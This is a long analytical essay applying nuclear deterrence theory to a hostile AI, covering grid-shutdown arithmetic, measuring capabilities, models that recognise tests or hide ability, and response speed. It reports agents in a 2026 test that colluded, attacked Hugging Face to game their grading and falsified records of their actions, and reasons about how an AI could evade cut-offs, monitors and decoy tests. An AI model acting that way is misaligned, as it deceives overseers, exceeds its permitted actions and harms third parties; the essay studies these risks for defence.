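A rogue AI would find it harder than a state to disarm its opponents, because these would include every nuclear power that might act against it. It would also start without satellites or warheads, unless people had put it in charge of theirs. But it might not need to disarm anyone. Missile submarines are built to destroy fixed targets in an enemy country. A rogue AI's data centres could be in the submarine's own country, or in a dozen others that had done nothing wrong, leaving the crew of a surviving submarine with no target they would want to hit.

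A reader of *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argued that an AI system able to restore itself from backups might accept losing 99 per cent of its own side if it destroyed the enemy completely. Generous and colleagues also doubt that people could deter a powerful rogue AI. They write that even physical force might stop working once the AI could copy itself and secure its own computing power or energy. Even if a system did care about losing its data centres, nuclear warheads would be a very clumsy way to threaten them.

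### Command links and the people behind them

An attacker that cannot find the submarines might try to stop orders from reaching them. The American nuclear command system is made up of more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars, command centres and communications links. Governments build backup routes for orders, and some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the biggest uncertainty but thinks it would be very hard to prepare. An attacker cannot test malware on the real network without risking discovery, and the accuracy of any replica would depend on how much the attacker knows about the secret network.

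That obstacle might be smaller for an AI system already working inside the network. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to add AI tools to their nuclear command systems. If one of those tools turned hostile, it might know the network better than any foreign hacker. The Federation of American Scientists' *2026 on the precipice* (2026) argues that modernising the American system requires better governance and resilience as well as new equipment.

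In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) note that nuclear weapons are fairly simple and not on any network, so nobody can hack them directly. An AI system could instead interfere with launch orders or kill the American president, who has sole authority to launch. The United States could let more people give the order, but this would raise the risk of an unauthorised or accidental launch.

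Britain has partly solved the problem of how to retaliate if everyone in London is dead. If a submarine commander concludes that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country, the commander opens a letter from the prime minister, which may contain an order to retaliate. This works only if the crew can recognise what has happened and know whom to blame. That might be reasonably clear after a nuclear attack, but Generous and colleagues warn that a slow-acting biological weapon might be impossible to trace. If one were used, a commander might never have reason to open the letter, even if the country was dying.

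Biological attack also threatens the people who would have to retaliate. A submarine already on patrol might be one of the safest places during an epidemic, but its crew could have caught a slow-acting disease before sailing. On land, much depends on how many people know how to carry out the retaliation. Suppose a disease kills nine people in ten, each with the same independent chance of survival. If shutting down a power station takes two particular people, the chance that both survive is 1 per cent. If any two of 50 trained people can do it, the chance that enough survive is about 97 per cent.

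Gruetzemacher proposes requiring two people to be physically present to restart a power station, but not to shut it down. Killing the staff would then make it harder for an AI system to get its electricity back. A system that no longer needs human workers poses the greatest danger of a biological attack.

### Weapons that hurt their owners

American missiles aimed at Soviet cities would have done their immediate damage to the other side, but people's strongest weapons against an AI system would hurt people at least as much as the system. The system's weights can be stored for years without power, whereas people need water within days and some hospital patients need electricity constantly. A blackout long enough to stop every copy of the system would therefore kill a great many people first, and the copies might start up again when the power returned.

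*AI Takeover Failsafes*, an informal online table of possible last resorts, suggests that the mere existence of electromagnetic pulse weapons would deter an AI system, because the system would have to take them into account. But a weapon that might kill millions of its owner's people is a weak deterrent if the system expects the owner not to use it.

A rough calculation shows when people would have good reason to use one. Suppose an AI system has attacked, and people are deciding whether to shut down the power grid. Let x be the chance that the system will kill everyone if they do nothing, s the share of people the shutdown would kill, and w the chance that the shutdown would stop the system. If people do nothing, the expected share who die is x. If they shut down the grid, it is s + (1 − s)(1 − w)x. The shutdown therefore costs fewer lives only if

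x > s / (1 − (1 − s)(1 − w)).

The table gives the smallest x that would justify a shutdown.

| Chance that the shutdown works (w) | If it would kill 30% of people | If it would kill 5% of people |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 32% | 6% |
| 50% | 46% | 10% |
| 10% | 81% | 34% |
| 0% | Never justified | Never justified |

The death percentages are only illustrative, and the calculation ignores harms such as permanent subjugation, which might justify acting sooner. But it shows why Gruetzemacher's reserves could matter so much. With an even chance of success, cutting deaths from 30 to 5 per cent of the population lowers the threshold from 46 to 10 per cent. Without the reserves, an AI system might avoid a shutdown just by keeping leaders unsure whether it meant to kill everyone.

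Striking back could also provoke other countries. Vermeer warns that nuclear explosions above foreign territory would look exactly like the start of a nuclear attack, and that even friendly nuclear powers might respond with their own weapons. Governments could agree in advance on when they would use such weapons and how they would announce it. In a crisis, though, each would have to believe the announcement, and a capable AI system might be able to forge or block it. The threat of a worldwide pulse is therefore partly a threat to start a nuclear war among people, which would cause the kind of harm the threat was meant to deter.

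### Holding humanity hostage

There is also a moral objection to threatening to ruin human civilisation if an AI system attacks. Nuclear deterrence already put innocent people at risk to influence their governments. This threat would endanger the people it was meant to protect, most of whom would have had no say in building the system or making the threat.

Supporters can answer that a successful threat harms nobody, and that people have little left to lose if an AI system is about to kill them all. The second point justifies a desperate attempt to stop the system, but not revenge. As the bottom row of the table shows, a shutdown with no chance of working can only add to the deaths, because it would kill people the system might have spared, such as the tens of millions who keep its machines running. A government that cared about the survivors would have no good reason to carry out such a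 threat, and the AI system could work this out beforehand.

A reply in *mutual assured destruction used against agi*, the thread about the asteroid base, pointed out that the device might go off by accident. If the device cut the yearly chance that AI would kill everyone from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, but had a 0.6 per cent chance each year of going off by mistake, people would be in more danger with it than without it.

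This objection is strong against any device whose only purpose is to destroy everything, but weak against isolating a data centre or disconnecting part of a network, which would endanger far fewer people and might stop the attack. A national blackout falls in between, and whether it would be defensible depends on how likely it is to stop the attack and how many people it would kill.

The scruples behind the objection also make threats of retaliation less believable. Winter-Levy says that ethical and political constraints helped keep the United States from attacking the Soviet Union when only the Americans had nuclear weapons. An AI system could expect similar constraints to stop people from retaliating in a way that would kill millions of their own. In the discussion under *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, its author worries that automation could tempt leaders to care less about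 civilians once they no longer needed them to run the economy or fight. Such leaders might make more convincing threats. Stockpiling food and medicine would also make the threat of a shutdown more believable, and it would save lives if one happened.

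## Whether each side can see what the other can do

A threat to cut off an AI system's power can deter the system only if it knows that people could carry the threat out. People need to know roughly what the system could do to them before they can decide what to threaten. Nuclear rivals have the same needs, and over several decades they found ways to meet most of them.

### What nuclear rivals can count

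In the late 1950s, American officials knew so little about Soviet missiles that many feared a "missile gap" in Moscow's favour, and Soviet boasts added to that fear. In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers for intercontinental missiles. The United States had been ahead all along, but by then it had already sped up its own missile programmes.

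In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them. Later treaties added inspections. New START, which took effect in 2011, allowed the United States and Russia 18 inspections each per year and required them to exchange data regularly on missiles, launchers and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 and the treaty expired in February 2026, so each country now knows less about the other's warheads. Both can still use satellites to count silos, bombers and submarines.

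A country can photograph a rival's missile submarines in the shipyard and count their launch tubes to estimate how many missiles could be fired in retaliation, but it does not know where the submarines are once they dive. In Tan's calculation, the known number makes the damage from retaliation, D, hard to underestimate, while the unknown positions keep the chance of disarming the defender, π, low. Both effects raise the prize needed to justify an attack, and both governments can work this out.

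It would be dangerous for a government to know where every enemy submarine was but have to guess how many missiles they carried. The government could aim at every submarine and might persuade itself that few missiles would survive an attack.

### Strength that developers cannot measure

People know where most of the computers running AI systems are, because large data centres are hard to hide, but they are unsure what those systems can do. This puts them closer to the dangerous situation in which one side can locate the other's forces but can't judge their strength.

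In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities because it had too few hard tasks. It judged that the model probably could not reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said a more confident answer would take more time, tests and information. After examining Mythos 5.2 in September, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research but was again uncertain. Kinniment and colleagues report that these abilities are getting harder to measure as they improve.

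Even with better access, outsiders can remain unsure what a company's models can do. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data from the company. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought the models could plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. In its October assessment of Anthropic, METR wrote that much of the evidence it could not publish had several plausible interpretations, and that the company's own researchers were also very unsure how to combine it.

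People know more about how fast AI is improving than about how capable it is. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworks METR's estimates of the longest software tasks that models can complete half the time. The rate of growth changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the figures for how long the tasks take people could make the estimates wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the true figure behind an estimate of 12 hours could be as low as 5 or as high as 28. Cotra points out that METR has few very long tasks and often has to guess how long they would take people. McNamara would have been in a similar position if he had known how fast the number of Soviet missiles was doubling, but not whether there were 100 or 500.

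### Models that recognise tests

All these measurements depend on a model behaving in a test as it would elsewhere. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell if a record of an AI conversation came from a test or from real use. Given one of each, the models would pick out the test 76 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In each developer's family of closed models, the newest did best. The benchmark does not measure whether models act on what they notice.

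There is some evidence that AI models can recognise tests and behave differently in them. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model recognised the test it was taking. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports that telling Fable 5.2 it was in a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut its rate of cheating from 34 to 7 per cent. Telling Fable 5.1 the same thing had little effect, cutting its rate from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days and used one test environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

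Anthropic has also looked for signs of test awareness inside its models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company linked such awareness to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of its audits of Mythos 5.2, up from 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how those choices changed the model's behaviour, so outsiders can't tell how far to discount the results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess one leading model because its frequent remarks about being tested made the results unreliable.

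Deliberate underperformance is harder to study because researchers do not know which ordinary models, if any, are doing it. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained two models to hide some of their ability and mixed them with three honest ones. A team of investigators classified only one of the five correctly, missing one of the two that were hiding ability and accusing all three honest ones. With more access, the team got two right, while guessing would have averaged two and a half. The researchers meant the game to be hard and gave the honest models distracting quirks. A model that hid its ability without being trained to might be easier or harder to catch.

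Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The limitations it lists include the possibility that these capabilities are stronger, and test awareness more common, than the company believes.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. It meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives a detailed outside account. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies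 AI safety.

The agents wanted a good score. Many had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed, and they hoped that Hugging Face held clues to how OpenAI would grade the test. They recognised that the attack was outside their instructions, but more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on their message board at the time quickly joined in.

OpenAI had already had a warning on 4 July, when heavy traffic from agents caused an outage in an internal software store. The company investigated, paused some tests and switched to a fresh system, which erased the messages agents had left on the old one. It approved a restart on 7 July, and agents were exchanging messages again the next day.

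Together, the agents did things that Wijk and colleagues think a single agent of similar ability could not have done, even if it ran for a very long time. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Testing one agent at a time would have revealed little of this. Karnofsky assumes that AI systems would cooperate, and the incident makes this more plausible, at least for copies of one model, since about 95 per cent of the agents ran on the same internal OpenAI model.

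The records were also unreliable, because agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined. Every case the investigators found was a small and obvious experiment, and the agents whose reasoning they read were trying to fool an automatic grader, not people. But the investigators could not rule out more careful falsification, which would have been harder to spot.

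The investigation had other limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the period they could examine and could redact what they published. They did not study whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that some of their judgement calls were affected by a concern about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators.

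The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The agents made mistakes that took some time to catch, and the investigators could not be sure that none of the agents had lied. Cold War analysts sometimes misread satellite photographs, but they did not have to consider whether the other side controlled the camera.

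### What AI systems can read about people

An AI system can learn about people more easily than people can learn about it. Governments publish budgets and debate laws publicly, and developers describe their tests and safeguards in detail. Models learn from such text during training and can look up much of the rest. A system could read Vermeer's reasons for doubting three ways of fighting a rogue AI, and Gruetzemacher's rule for when authorities should move to a harsher class of response.

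The agents in the July incident did this on a small scale. They read the published paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would check their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by cheating. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but instead of submitting them, they spent days looking for ways around a check that, as far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had never included.

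A safeguard that did not exist therefore changed what hundreds of agents did. This is mildly encouraging for deterrence, because the agents found a public description of the safeguard and took it seriously. But they did not stop cheating, and their belief in the safeguard gave them a reason to tamper with the evidence.

A deterrent has to be public, and an opponent can study whatever is public. Nuclear powers therefore announce that their submarines exist but keep the patrol routes secret. Cryptographers similarly design codes to stay safe even if the enemy knows everything except the key.

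People could apply the same rule to AI. Suppose they announce that 10 of 100 data centres have a hidden manual cut-off, and suppose an AI system could tamper with 50 of the centres before anyone noticed. If people choose the ten at random and the system doesn't know which they are, its chance of disabling all the cut-offs is about 0.06 per cent. If it obtains the list, it has to tamper with only those ten. The list would be hard to protect in an organisation that uses AI systems to read its email and manage its buildings.

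Tests can also conceal real chances to seize power. If, for example, 99 of every 100 apparent chances are staged, a system that can't tell which are real has to be careful with all of them, much as an attacker has to treat decoy missiles as real.

| How often the system sorts real from staged correctly | Chance that an opportunity it judges real is real |
|---|---|
| 90% | 8% |
| 99% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 91% |

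By this calculation, a model may recognise tests well enough to spoil a safety evaluation but still be far too unreliable at it to risk an attack. The models that Li and colleagues tested are well short of 99 per cent. But newer models are better at recognising tests, and a convincing chance to take over the world is much harder to fake than an ordinary conversation.

### Weak, harmless or waiting

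An AI system that scores badly on a test of dangerous abilities may be weak or hiding its strength, and one that behaves well may be harmless or waiting for a better opportunity. Suppose that one system in ten is strong, hostile and patient, and that the rest are harmless and always pass people's tests. Suppose also that shutting a system down does people 5 units of harm, and leaving a hostile one running does them 100. People should then shut down any system with more than a 5 per cent chance of being hostile.

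| Share of hostile systems that the tests catch | Chance that a system that passes is hostile | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | Shut it down |
| 50% | 5.3% | Shut it down |
| 90% | 1.1% | Leave it running |

With the two weaker tests, people would do best to shut down every system, even though at least nine in ten of those that passed would be harmless. Real developers would probably accept more risk, because they would lose a great deal by shutting everything down, but their suspicion would be reasonable.

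A harmless system could do little to show that it is harmless. A hostile system could also point to a good record, and inviting inspection might not help, since the investigators in the auditing game accused every honest model. If a harmless system cared about finishing its work, it would share some of a hostile system's reasons to avoid a shutdown, and acting on them would make it look hostile.

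Proving strength is also difficult for an AI system. A country can test a nuclear bomb in a desert and still have a credible weapon, because the test does not help its rivals stop the next one. An AI system that relied on an undiscovered security flaw would lose its advantage by demonstrating the flaw, and the demonstration might look like the start of an attack. The system may also lack an accurate estimate of its own strength.

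Both sides therefore have reason to plan for the worst. People have to allow for the possibility that a system is stronger than its scores suggest. A system that had read the reasoning behind the table might expect to be shut down however well it behaved. Even if neither side wanted a conflict, they could disagree badly about who would win one. Goldstein counts such disagreement among the main causes of war.

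### What better instruments could show

The most promising result for measuring capabilities comes from the same auditing game. Taylor and colleagues found that brief training with a single correct answer restored the full performance of every model that had been hiding ability. Developers could use such training to measure a model's ability on tasks with known answers. They could not reliably use it to identify which models had been hiding ability, because it sometimes improved honest models as well. They also could not supply a correct answer for a task that nobody has done, such as disarming a nuclear power.

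Good tests can prove that an AI has an ability but not that it lacks one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, has a related worry about Anthropic's tests for biological risk. Each new model does somewhat better than the last, and Mowshowitz is not convinced that the tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, might reveal things that a model's answers leave out. Heidari and colleagues examined six models with published weights and found that each had an internal signal distinguishing tests from ordinary use, yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers showed no sign of this awareness. The signal's strength was also almost no help in predicting which answers would mention a test. Researchers can therefore find out that a model represents something without knowing how that will affect its behaviour.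 They also need the model's weights, which they might not have for a foreign developer's system.

Models' written reasoning may currently be more useful. The agents in July worked hard to falsify their actions but did little to disguise their reasoning, which is largely why the investigators could reconstruct their motives. That could change if models learn to expect people to read their reasoning.

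Monitoring compute is the closest equivalent to counting missiles. Governments could track sales of advanced chips, look for buildings that use a great deal of power, and require developers to report large training runs. This would give people an upper limit on how many copies of a large model could run at once, and some warning of a rival's project. It would not show how capable each copy was. If better algorithms each year tripled the work a chip could do, then after two years 100,000 chips could do what 900,000 do now. The count would also miss small models on household devices.

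Counting chips would not have exposed the attack on Hugging Face either. OpenAI had launched the agents in a planned test, so an inspector would have seen a company using its computers for AI research.

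## How much faster AI systems act than people decide

Seeing an attack helps only if people still have time to respond. An intercontinental missile from Russia would reach the United States in just under half an hour, and one from a submarine near the American coast might take 10 to 15 minutes. According to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, launching a reply takes two minutes for American land-based missiles and twelve for those on submarines. In an intercontinental missile attack, that leaves at most 18 to 28 minutes for officers to recognise and report it and for the president to hear the options and choose. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) cites estimates that the president would have less than ten of those minutes. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, gives a similar figure in The Japan Times (2017).

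### Launching on warning

Leaders have to decide quickly mainly because an attack would destroy some of their weapons. Missile silos cannot move, so a government that expects to lose them may launch on warning, which means firing the missiles as soon as its sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. A 1968 history of the US Strategic Air Command, published by the National Security Archive, suggests that a "fire on warning doctrine was the best military answer" to Soviet submarine missiles aimed at American silos.

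Even that answer left little time. A 1975 RAND report in the same collection says Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president decided to launch. If the attacking missiles took 15 minutes to arrive, officers and the president would have had at most eight minutes to detect them and decide. The decision would also have been final, because a missile, unlike a bomber, cannot turn back.

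Submarines at sea made it much safer to wait and check whether an alarm was real. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress requested, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) agree that survivable forces make a decision less urgent, but they advise keeping the option of a prompt launch because it complicates an enemy's plans. They add that a president might lose contact with the forces, and that an attack aimed at national leaders is the most worrying threat to decision time.

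### Attacks by AI agents

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its Claude models to try to spy on about 30 organisations. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work and, at its busiest, carried out several operations a second. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step.

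Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that AI agents helped an attacker do weeks of work in less than a day (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours*). Amazon watched another agent attack a decoy server (Faisal, 2026, *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes*). The agent took 348 milliseconds to pick out the tool that would give it login details, and it had tried those details within ten seconds.

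The agent's 94 actions in 12.7 minutes average one every eight seconds. *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) cites Unit 42's account of another attack, in which an agent ran about 800 commands in 140 minutes, or one every ten or eleven seconds. Unit 42 measured a median gap of 23.9 seconds when a human was in charge. The comparison is rough because it sets an average against a median, but it suggests that a single agent may be only two or three times as fast as a skilled person at a keyboard. Agents gain more from working in large numbers and without sleep than from this speed.

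The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 involved hundreds of agents. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, most of which failed. Failed actions mattered little because the agents could quickly try something else. Much of the intrusion took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company has since changed its alerting so that serious alerts reach somebody within minutes on any day of the week.

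OpenAI was running the agents, but it took longer to notice the attack than their victim, Hugging Face, did. According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer worried about its own data. Forlini adds that an internal alert went off at OpenAI on 19 July, and that on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, the company found evidence that its own agents were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

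Slow detection of computer intrusions is an older problem than AI. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) found that criminals in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to spread beyond the first machine they broke into, and 27 seconds in the fastest case. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, found that intruders that year went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, up from 11. Both companies' figures cover attacks with and without AI, and long-running espionage accounts for much of the increase Mandiant found. An AI system that attacked today would benefit from a delay that human intruders already exploit.

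### How long a shutdown would take to authorise

Nobody knows how long a government would need to order a drastic shutdown, because none has tried. Officials would have to confirm the attack, consult the companies that run the power stations and data centres, and probably talk to other governments. Anthropic took ten days to work out the full extent of the spying campaign after detecting it, although it banned accounts as it found them. OpenAI took a week to learn that it needed to stop its own agents, which it could have done without asking anyone's permission.

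Gruetzemacher would require extremely high confidence and approval at the highest political level before a government shut down power and production, and doubts that a government could become that confident quickly. This caution is reasonable, since a shutdown could cut off food, water and medical care. But a response could then easily take days or weeks, while an attack might take hours.

Preparation could shorten the time people take to decide. A president can order a nuclear launch within minutes because officials have written and rehearsed the procedure and given one person the authority. Criminals have become faster in a similar way. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* reports that the median time one group took to give another access to a hacked network fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's software during the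 original break-in, so they don't need to arrange a handover afterwards. Governments could agree beforehand on who may disconnect which data centres, and on what evidence.

### Where machines have to wait

Much of what a hostile AI system would need to do depends on things that do not speed up when it thinks faster.

| Activity | What limits the speed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up a copy on another machine | Moving and starting a very large file | About an hour in Palisade's test |
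| Breaking into a network | Trial and error | From minutes to days |
| Persuading people | How fast each person reads, thinks and acts | Varies by person, but a system can talk to thousands at once |
| Building a missile submarine | Materials, shipyards and testing | About 11 years for the first Columbia-class boat |

Factories and robots also take months or years to build, so the difference in speed is greatest at the start of a conflict, when the two sides would fight over computers, networks and machines that already exist. Over the following months, both sides would have to wait for deliveries and repairs, and people could use that time to cut cables, guard buildings and organise.

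The slowness of physical work offers people only limited protection, because an AI system could choose when to act and do the slow work beforehand, perhaps by persuading people to build the robots and factories for ordinary commercial reasons. It could also plan much faster than its opponents. While a cabinet spent a day discussing its response, 10,000 copies of a system could do about 27 years of work. Some of that work would be redundant or wrong, and none of it would speed up physical processes such as the setting of concrete, but it could help the system make better use of the machines it already controlled.

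### The flash crash

Financial markets had machines that acted faster than people well before AI agents existed. On 6 May 2010, when the market was already falling, a computer program began selling E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, it sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. At one point the price fell 5 per cent in four and a half minutes.

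At 2:45:28 p.m., the exchange's computers automatically stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Falling prices can trigger automatic sell orders, which push prices down further. The pause gives new orders time to arrive and match these sell orders, according to FIA, a futures industry association. Buyers came back and the price stabilised. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with the recovery. It had an interest in saying so, but the timing supports the claim.

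The pause covered only one exchange. Some shares kept trading elsewhere at absurd prices, including a penny. In June, regulators approved a rule that would stop trading in a share on every American exchange for five minutes if its price moved 10 per cent within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). An AI system that can run in several companies' data centres poses the same problem, because pausing it at one company would leave its copies running at the others.

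Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers of this kind for accidents, such as AI systems whose reactions to one another spiral out of control. A breaker that fails should leave the systems disconnected. For a deliberate attack, the framework relies mainly on measures that people authorise one at a time, because an adversary adapts. A hostile system could keep its activity just below the level that trips a breaker, or trip one on purpose to disconnect the people trying to stop it.

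A pause also helps only if people know what to do with it. The five-second trading pause in 2010 was enough because traders had a fair idea of what the shares were worth. OpenAI's pause in early July 2026 only briefly interrupted its agents' messages. Nobody can undo a retaliatory strike the way exchanges, with regulators' permission, could cancel bad trades.

### Leaving retaliation to machines

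If people keep the decision to retaliate for themselves, they may be dead, cut off or still arguing when the chance passes. Delegating the decision to machines makes retaliation more certain, but it removes the human judgement that has stopped past mistakes, as when a Soviet officer in 1983 disbelieved a report of American missiles. The Soviet Union later partly automated retaliation with a system called Perimeter, which was meant to pass on launch orders if the leadership had been killed. By most accounts, it still left the final decision to officers in a bunker.

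Tan's calculation shows why delegation is tempting. Suppose an AI system has an even chance of disarming people if it attacks, loses 1 by attacking, and would lose 100 if people retaliated. The percentages below are only illustrative.

| Arrangement | Chance of retaliation if people's forces survive | Prize needed to justify an attack |
|---|---|---|
| People have an hour to decide | 20% | 22 |
| Machines retaliate immediately | 95% | 97 |
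| Machines retaliate immediately, but the attacker has an even chance of controlling them | 47.5% | about 50 |
| People have a month to decide | 80% | 82 |

By this measure, even machines that the attacker might control deter better than people who have to decide quickly. But the table shows only the effect on the attacker, not the harm from retaliating by mistake. It also leaves out the danger of guarding against AI by giving an AI system people's most dangerous weapons, because a hostile system could attack by taking over those weapons and using them against their owners.

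One compromise is to let AI systems do the analysis and leave the decision to people. The spies in Anthropic's case worked this way, and a few minutes of human review did not slow them down much. However, they relied on Claude's account of its own work, and Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented data. Officials with ten minutes to approve a shutdown on an AI system's advice might have little more real control than if the system had decided alone.

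Hugging Face had better results using AI to analyse the record of the July attack, which took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they did not distinguish investigators from attackers. The company switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines. Governments that expect to rely on AI in a crisis would need to choose and test models beforehand, preferably ones that are not copies of the model they might have to fight.

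It makes more sense to delegate an action to a machine if people can reverse it. A machine could disconnect a data centre for an hour on fairly weak evidence, because a mistake would lose only an hour's work. Human approval matters more as the potential harm becomes larger and harder to undo. Gruetzemacher likewise thinks automatic breakers are generally unsuitable for shutting down critical infrastructure, but says they might be appropriate, with extreme thresholds, if an attack had left people unable to act.

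### Defences that still work a month later

The last row of the table suggests a better solution, modelled on nuclear-armed submarines. Slow decisions would matter much less if people's defences and means of retaliation worked as well a month after an attack as in its first minute.

How much a delay weakens people's ability to respond to an AI system depends on how quickly their means of responding lose value. If each day of delay reduced their remaining chance of success by a tenth, a week would roughly halve it and a month would leave only 4 per cent of it. If each day reduced it by a hundredth, about three-quarters would remain after a month. A nuclear-armed submarine on patrol loses almost none of its value during a delay. Isolating an AI system at a single site loses nearly all its value as soon as a copy gets out, which could take less than an hour.

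The threat to destroy large data centres lasts longer, because the buildings cannot move and the chips take years to replace. It would still weaken if the system used the month to hide copies of itself elsewhere or to have armed robots or human allies guard the sites.

Delay could favour people if data centres had timers that cut the power unless people reset them each week, and if robots needed authorisations that expired. If a government took ten days to agree on a response, the timers would already have cut the power. An attacker would have to keep forging authorisations or forcing people to reset the timers, while the government would only have to withhold its help.

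These devices would sometimes stop machines by mistake. If 1,000 data centres had weekly timers, staff would have to reset them 52,000 times a year, and missing one reset in 10,000 would cause about five unwanted shutdowns a year. That seems tolerable as long as hospitals and water systems do not depend on any single data centre.

People would also have to survive the month and realise that they were under attack. A defence that can wait gives them time to investigate a suspicious event, but it does not help if nothing looks suspicious.

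## Whether mutual vulnerability discourages a first strike or provokes one

When two sides can each do the other grave harm, fear may keep both from attacking, or it may lead one to attack because it thinks the other is about to. The outcome depends largely on what each side expects to happen if it does nothing. An AI system that expects people to leave it alone has much to lose by attacking them, but one that expects to be shut down tomorrow may have almost nothing to lose.

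### Fear of the other side's fear

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, imagined taking a gun downstairs at night and meeting an armed burglar. Both men would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects him to shoot, so either may fire in self-defence. A small temptation to strike first might grow into a large one in this way.

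To see whether it would, Schelling gave each side a payoff of 1 if neither attacks, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, −0.5 for suffering one and 0 if both attack at once. He added a chance that each side would attack irrationally or by mistake, and assumed that both sides knew these chances. If the chance is 20 per cent for each, each side expects 0.64 from holding back and 0.4 from attacking, so both plan to hold back. If it is 80 per cent for one side and 20 per cent for the other, the side with the lower chance expects 0.1 from attacking and −0.14 from holding back. It therefore attacks, and the other side, foreseeing this, attacks too.

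With these payoffs, the threshold is 50 per cent. More generally, if peace is worth 1 and a successful surprise attack is worth h, a side should hold back as long as the other's chance of attacking without good reason is below 1 − h. When both players calculate this way, fear adds nothing to the danger until that chance exceeds the threshold. Both then attack, without fear having built up step by step.

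Fear can build up between two nervous, armed people, because each becomes more likely to shoot when the other looks nervous. Schelling showed that calculating governments can behave in much the same way if they rely on imperfect warning systems. A government that fears an attack will accept weaker evidence that one is under way, which makes it more likely to launch by mistake. Its opponent then has reason to lower its own standard of evidence.

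An AI system might be the calculating player and people the nervous ones. The system would not be frightened, but it would take their nervousness as a sign that an attack was more likely, and it might strike once the chance of attack passed a certain threshold. Schelling's more reassuring result also assumes that each side knows how likely the other is to attack without good reason, which people and AI systems would have to guess.

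### Security that threatens the other side

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, described a related problem that arises even between states that want only to keep what they have. A state often cannot make itself safer without making others less safe. Britain, for example, needed a navy that could protect its shipping, but any such navy could also cut off Germany's trade and colonies.

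Jervis argued that the severity of this dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether states can tell offensive forces from defensive ones.

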